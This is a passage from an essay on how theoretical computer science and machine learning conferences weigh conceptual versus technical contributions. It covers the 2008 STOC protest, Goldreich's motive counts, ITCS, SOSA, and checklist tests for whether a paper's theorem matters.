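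Cohn saw little evidence that committees undervalued concepts, but he found the complaint about simplicity convincing and would have campaigned on that alone. Beame mostly agreed. In his experience, committees were good at accepting papers that introduced new kinds of problem but worse at crediting a new approach that only gave another proof of a known result, so authors and committees would look for some small improvement to justify accepting it.

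A commenter named Piotr thought the real cause was a lack of space. Submissions had risen sharply while the number of accepted papers had stayed flat or fallen, and a committee with few places will prefer a safe paper that solves a known problem to a risky one that proposes a new model. Aaronson agreed and suggested accepting 100 or 120 papers instead of about 80. Vadhan opposed this because a larger conference would probably need parallel sessions, and people would then hear fewer talks from outside their own specialties.

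### What the STOC committee did

Members of the STOC 2008 committee had already agreed, before it met, to be more open to conceptual papers that lacked technical depth, according to Lee (2008), in *STOC Business Meeting, Part I*. They also added a sentence to the call for papers encouraging work that broadened the reach of theory or raised important new problems, and FOCS 2008 kept that sentence.

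STOC accepted 80 of 325 submissions, or 24.6%. Beame put the conference's long-run average at about a third, which fits Piotr's point about space. Lee reports that the committee accepted five of 13 papers on congestion and game theory and none of 13 on metric embeddings, a more purely mathematical topic. These numbers are too small to attribute the difference to the new policy. At the overall acceptance rate, a given topic with 13 submissions would get five or more accepted about one time in five and none about one time in forty. Lee also picked these two topics because their results stood out.

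Lee thought "simplicity is a virtue" was not enough to guide a program committee. Theorists study idealized versions of real problems, so they need some way to tell whether they can learn anything from a new version. Lee often asks how much the mathematics had to change. If a small adjustment to an old algorithm solves the new problem, the two problems may not be very different.

In the comments, Lee illustrated this with a spoof abstract about a satellite that has to photograph a list of sites as quickly as possible, where some sites take longer to photograph than others. Its algorithm is supposedly fast and always within 50% of the best possible time. This sounds useful, but the satellite has to photograph every site, so the total time spent taking photographs is the same for every route, and a standard route-planning method solves the problem. Applications, like theorems, can be included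 just to impress, and a committee that rewarded conceptual claims without checking the mathematics would get more papers that do this.

### Goldreich's count of motives

Goldreich didn't think the 2008 protest had worked. In *What's wrong with STOC/FOCS?* (2009), he blamed competition. He argued that researchers had started to talk more about which papers were accepted than about what the papers contained, and that a committee running a competition finds it easier to argue about difficulty than importance. The most objective evidence he could offer was the many awards the field had recently introduced, including best paper awards at both conferences.

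Goldreich described the bias with scores out of ten, based on his impressions rather than committee records. He said committees often accepted papers with a 6 or 7 for technical difficulty and a 3 or 4 for their conceptual message, but rarely accepted papers with a 4 for difficulty and a 7 for their message. A committee that adds up weighted scores would prefer a paper with 6 and 3 to one with 4 and 7 only if it gave difficulty more than twice the weight of the message.

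In *On the status of intellectual values in TOC*, Goldreich (2011) looked for firmer evidence by reading papers from four STOC conferences and classifying their reasons for studying a problem as "intellectual" (curiosity or understanding) or "instrumental" (practical use, better performance or technical achievement). He also noted whether intellectual motives were explicit or implicit.

| Motive | 1983 | 1991 | 1998 | 2007 |
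|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual, stated | 43% | 38% | 50% | 21% |
| Intellectual, implied | 17% | 38% | 35% | 38% |
| Mixed | 31% | 17% | 10% | 35% |
| Instrumental | 9% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| Papers read | 54 | 58 | 20 | 77 |

The share of papers with a stated intellectual motive halved between 1983 and 2007, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The share also fell among papers exploring new territory, from 21 of 38 to 5 of 23. This counts against an explanation Goldreich considered, that the field had matured and authors following up on known problems may not repeat why those problems matter.

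The study is weak evidence of a turn toward difficulty, though. The total share of intellectual motives, stated or implied, was 59% in 1983 and 58% in 2007, so authors may only have become less explicit about them. Goldreich did all the classifying himself, knew which year each paper came from, and couldn't state the rule he used. He also counted both practical usefulness and technical difficulty as instrumental motives, although a shift toward practical use might make research more relevant. The most telling evidence is a few papers from 2007, at most five, that gave a problem's difficulty as the main reason for studying it. None of the earlier papers did.

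Because the count stops in 2007, it can't show whether the statement changed anything. In a 2018 addition to *More on bad attitudes that gain dominance in TOC* (2016), Goldreich writes that everyone pays lip service to conceptual contributions but very few reviewers give them real credit. He still calls the two conferences "weight-lifting competitions" in his list of *Essays and Opinions*, last updated in August 2025. He is one observer with a long-held view, and he may not notice improvements. The FOCS 2026 organizers now ask authors to describe a paper's importance and its key technical and conceptual ideas, as the signatories wanted, though reviewers can ignore the answers.

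### A conference for concepts

Some of the signatories also helped to start a new conference, and six of the ten sat on its first steering committee. Andrew Yao launched it as Innovations in Computer Science (ICS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2010, and it became Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) in 2012, according to ITCS. Aaronson (2017), in *ITCS'2018*, says the statement led to the conference's creation.

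ICS told its program committee to give significant weight to a paper's conceptual message and to favor new directions. It planned to accept only about 30 papers, to leave time for discussion, and at first it paid travel costs for one author per paper.

Luca Trevisan objected in 2009 that such efforts would create an imbalance rather than correct one, at the expense of the "necessary, hard, and unglamorous technical work". Goldreich replied that he saw no such danger in the near future and would fight it if he ever saw it.

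The first meeting made some difference to how people presented their work. Sterling (2010), in *Guest Post on ICS 2010*, found the talks unusually accessible and felt less pressure to include a "Mandatory Scary Formula Slide" to prove the research was rigorous. But *ICS Papers Announced* (2009), a blog post about the program, expresses surprise at the inclusion of a number of papers on mainstream coding and information theory. Goldreich thought the program looked very good and somewhat more conceptual than usual, but felt the committee hadn't escaped the competitive attitudes that worried him.

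A new conference also has to persuade employers that its papers count. In *ICS 2011* (2010), another blogger asked whether researchers should list ICS papers on a CV alongside papers from STOC and FOCS. An author looking for a job might sensibly have sent a conceptual paper to ICS only after the older conferences had rejected it, or might not have written it at all.

### Did ITCS keep its purpose?

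The ITCS calls for papers have moved away from their original emphasis on conceptual work. In 2017, ITCS still sought research with a "strong conceptual message". The 2018 call kept that phrase but added that the conference welcomed both conceptual and technical contributions. By 2024, ITCS was seeking bold agendas that "could be conceptual, technical, or methodological", and the 2027 call is similar.

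The change may be smaller than it looks. The first call already listed new techniques among its examples of a conceptual message, and Goldreich has always insisted that a technique can be one. ITCS still invites preliminary visions and surprising connections, and it tells authors that the committee will especially value simple, straightforward writing. However, the 2027 call announces a new best paper award, and Goldreich had cited prizes of that kind as evidence of what was wrong with STOC and FOCS.

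ITCS has also grown. It accepted 61 papers in 2017, including five invited ones. In 2026 it accepted 118 of 325 submissions, according to ITCS's *17th Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science Conference* (2026). STOC received the same number of submissions in 2008, but ITCS's 36% acceptance rate gives its committee less need to play safe than STOC's had. The conference still keeps everyone in one room, as Vadhan wanted, but each talk lasts only about ten minutes. Each session's chair gives a short "rant" about what is new in the papers and how they are connected, so someone at least explains the ideas in public.

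None of this shows what the committee rewards. The 2026 program ranges from "Differential Privacy from Axioms" to a paper on error-correcting codes with a hard-to-understand title, but titles are poor evidence of how much weight reviewers gave to ideas. In a comment on Aaronson's 2017 post, one author wrote that three reviewers had disagreed about a conceptual paper sent to the conference in its early days: one loved it, one had no clear opinion, and one thought it unpublishable junk. The author suggested reserving some places for papers that divide the reviewers. A committee that ranks papers by average score will tend to reject these, even if it has called for bold ideas.

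Goldreich hoped that a rival conference would push STOC and FOCS to change, but it could also have the opposite effect. If authors send their conceptual papers to ITCS, the STOC and FOCS committees see fewer of them and become more used to judging difficulty. In the 2008 discussion, Peter Shor described an earlier split, in which computational geometry researchers left together for their own conference after they had little chance of getting into STOC or FOCS and found few papers there that interested them.

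### Rewarding simplicity

Cohn's narrower goal, to treat simplicity as a virtue, now has its own conference, the Symposium on Simplicity in Algorithms (SOSA), which holds its tenth meeting in 2027. SOSA (2025) values simple algorithms because they reflect a better understanding of the problem, practitioners are more likely to use and trust them, and teachers can explain them more easily. The second reason links simplicity to relevance, since a hospital is more likely to adopt a method that its own staff can check.

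The European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA) has opened a separate track for papers that prove or explain a result in an especially clear, simple or elegant way. At ESA 2026, the track accepts these papers even if the result is already known. Beame said committees undervalued this kind of paper, and researchers who write one no longer have to find a small improvement to justify it.

SOSA's survival shows that theorists will write and review papers of this kind. It doesn't show that a simple proof now does better at STOC, or that a department would hire someone for writing one. A simple result can also be irrelevant. The continuity proof in the X-ray example could be three lines long and still add nothing to the paper.

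In *On changing STOC/FOCS*, Goldreich (2015) proposes that committees at the existing conferences choose from a range of formats and talk lengths, depending on who would benefit from hearing about the work. He estimates that if the bar for acceptance is 5.5 out of ten, at least two thirds of submissions deserve between 4.5 and 6.5, so a yes-or-no decision turns a tiny difference in quality into a large difference in attention. Under his proposal, an idea that takes two paragraphs to explain could get a short talk without its author having to make it look like more work than it was. Employers would also find it harder to read the program as a list of winners.

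### What machine learning has tried

Goldreich thought theorists could change their culture because there were relatively few of them. Machine learning is a much larger field. NeurIPS received 66 times as many papers in 2025 as STOC did in 2008, and no business meeting could get that many authors and reviewers to agree on what matters. Machine learning conferences have mostly changed their rules instead.

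A research community can tell reviewers to weigh criteria differently. The artificial intelligence conference that wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers in 2013 gave its reviewers an explicit rule, and many of them ignored it. STOC's committee members agreed on their own policy before they met, but even there nobody has shown that it changed the outcome.

The contribution types at NeurIPS should make a theorem added for show less valuable in a paper that reviewers judge by its usefulness to people outside the conference. But a theory paper with a deep theorem that answers the wrong question can do as well as before. It is too early to tell whether authors are changing their research.

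Position-paper tracks help researchers get conceptual work into conferences, including conceptual work on alignment, but the NeurIPS pilot accepted only 40 papers and did not change the main track's criteria.

Lipton and Steinhardt also proposed more surveys that look back over a topic and remove exaggerated claims and unnecessary material, and they wanted conferences to accept papers criticizing the field's problems and methods. They acknowledged a conflict of interest in the second proposal, since their own paper was an example. A good survey could reduce the reward an unnecessary theorem brings after publication, because readers would learn the method without it, though the original authors would still have the acceptance on their CVs.

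These measures apply at different points, and an author may notice only the weakest one. If a conference adds a track for simple ideas but employers count only main-track papers, a young researcher still has reason to make a simple idea look difficult. Theoretical computer science went further than machine learning, with a public protest, a new policy and two new conferences, but there is little evidence that its reviewers changed their habits.

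### Tests for a single paper

Readers, authors and reviewers can act before a conference changes. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or get a system to work. If they wouldn't, any theorem in it may be there to please reviewers.

They suggest that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper presents a simple idea that improves results and two others that didn't work. Another gets the same improvement by combining three ideas and never tests them separately. The first paper teaches readers more, but a reviewer may find the second more impressive. The same can happen with mathematics, as Golovin found when he simplified his proofs and got worse reviews.

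Readers can check a theorem's relevance in two more ways. The first is to delete the theorem and see whether the paper's main conclusion still holds. If it does, the theorem may be decoration. The second is to go through the theorem's assumptions and ask which ones fail in the case that motivated the paper. In the X-ray example, the second check would show that the forty-page proof wrongly assumes the two hospitals have the same scanners.

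The table applies all four to the theorem in the Adam paper, Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking, and MIRI's paper on learning with unbounded delays.

| Test | Adam | Power-seeking | Unbounded delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would I rely on it? | Not for training neural networks | Not for predicting what a trained system will do | Not for building a forecaster, which might learn too slowly |
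| Could a worse paper have looked better? | Yes, by hiding that the theorem covers only convex problems | Yes, by keeping an early version's stronger claim about resources | Yes, by making an easy proof look hard |
| Does the main conclusion survive without the theorem? | Yes | No | No |
| Which assumption fails? | The loss is convex | The policy is optimal | Computing power is unlimited |

Only the Adam theorem looks like decoration. The other two papers were written to present their theorems, so without the theorems there would be nothing to judge. In those papers, a reader can find the gap between the mathematics and the problem only by asking about reliance and assumptions. The second row is about the reader's judgment rather than the theorem. Kingma and Ba stated their theorem's limits, and Turner and colleagues toned down their claim about resources. A reviewer who would have preferred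 the bolder versions was rewarding the wrong thing.

### When the tests reject good theory

Each test can also lead reviewers to reject valuable theory, especially in a new subject. Nobody could have relied on Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation to get a computer working, because there were no general-purpose electronic computers. Thorup, though critical of the 2008 statement, agreed that rejecting Turing's paper would have been a mistake. In his view, Turing earned acceptance by arguing at length that such a simple model could capture computation in general. When no working system is possible, reviewers of early theory can ask for a similar argument.

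A reviewer wary of needless complexity may reject a first proof that is complicated for good reason. Thorup's example is the k-median problem, which asks where to put a fixed number of facilities, such as warehouses, to minimize the total distance to customers. Researchers took a long time to find the first algorithm of a standard type guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best answer, and longer to see how other standard techniques applied. They now have several simple solutions, but they reached them through complicated ones. The reviewer should ask whether the authors could have written a simpler paper at the time, which is hard to judge before anyone has written one.

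Deleting a theorem from a paper can remove something useful to later research. The case for Adam didn't depend on its theorem, but the theorem made a precise claim that others could check. Reddi and colleagues found an error in it, and the work that followed produced useful advice about the method's settings. Cutting the theorem would have improved Kingma and Ba's paper but might have delayed that work. Moving it to an appendix, with its limits stated, would have kept the claim available without using it to support the experiments.

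The question about assumptions is the easiest to misuse, because almost every theory has an assumption that fails. MIRI's forecaster needed unlimited computing power, although the problem it addressed arises because computing power is limited. But MIRI later tried to combine the strengths of the forecaster paper with those of another, and that work led to "Logical Induction", which an eminent machine learning researcher praised.

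A theorem's usefulness depends partly on how much its conclusion changes when the assumption is slightly wrong. Suppose the forty-page proof shows that the X-ray software needs 500 new scans if the two hospitals have identical scanners. Doctors can still use the theorem as a guide if a small difference between the scanners raises the number to 550, but not if it raises it to 50,000. Often nobody knows how much the number would change, and an author could say so in the introduction and name this as the next problem to solve.
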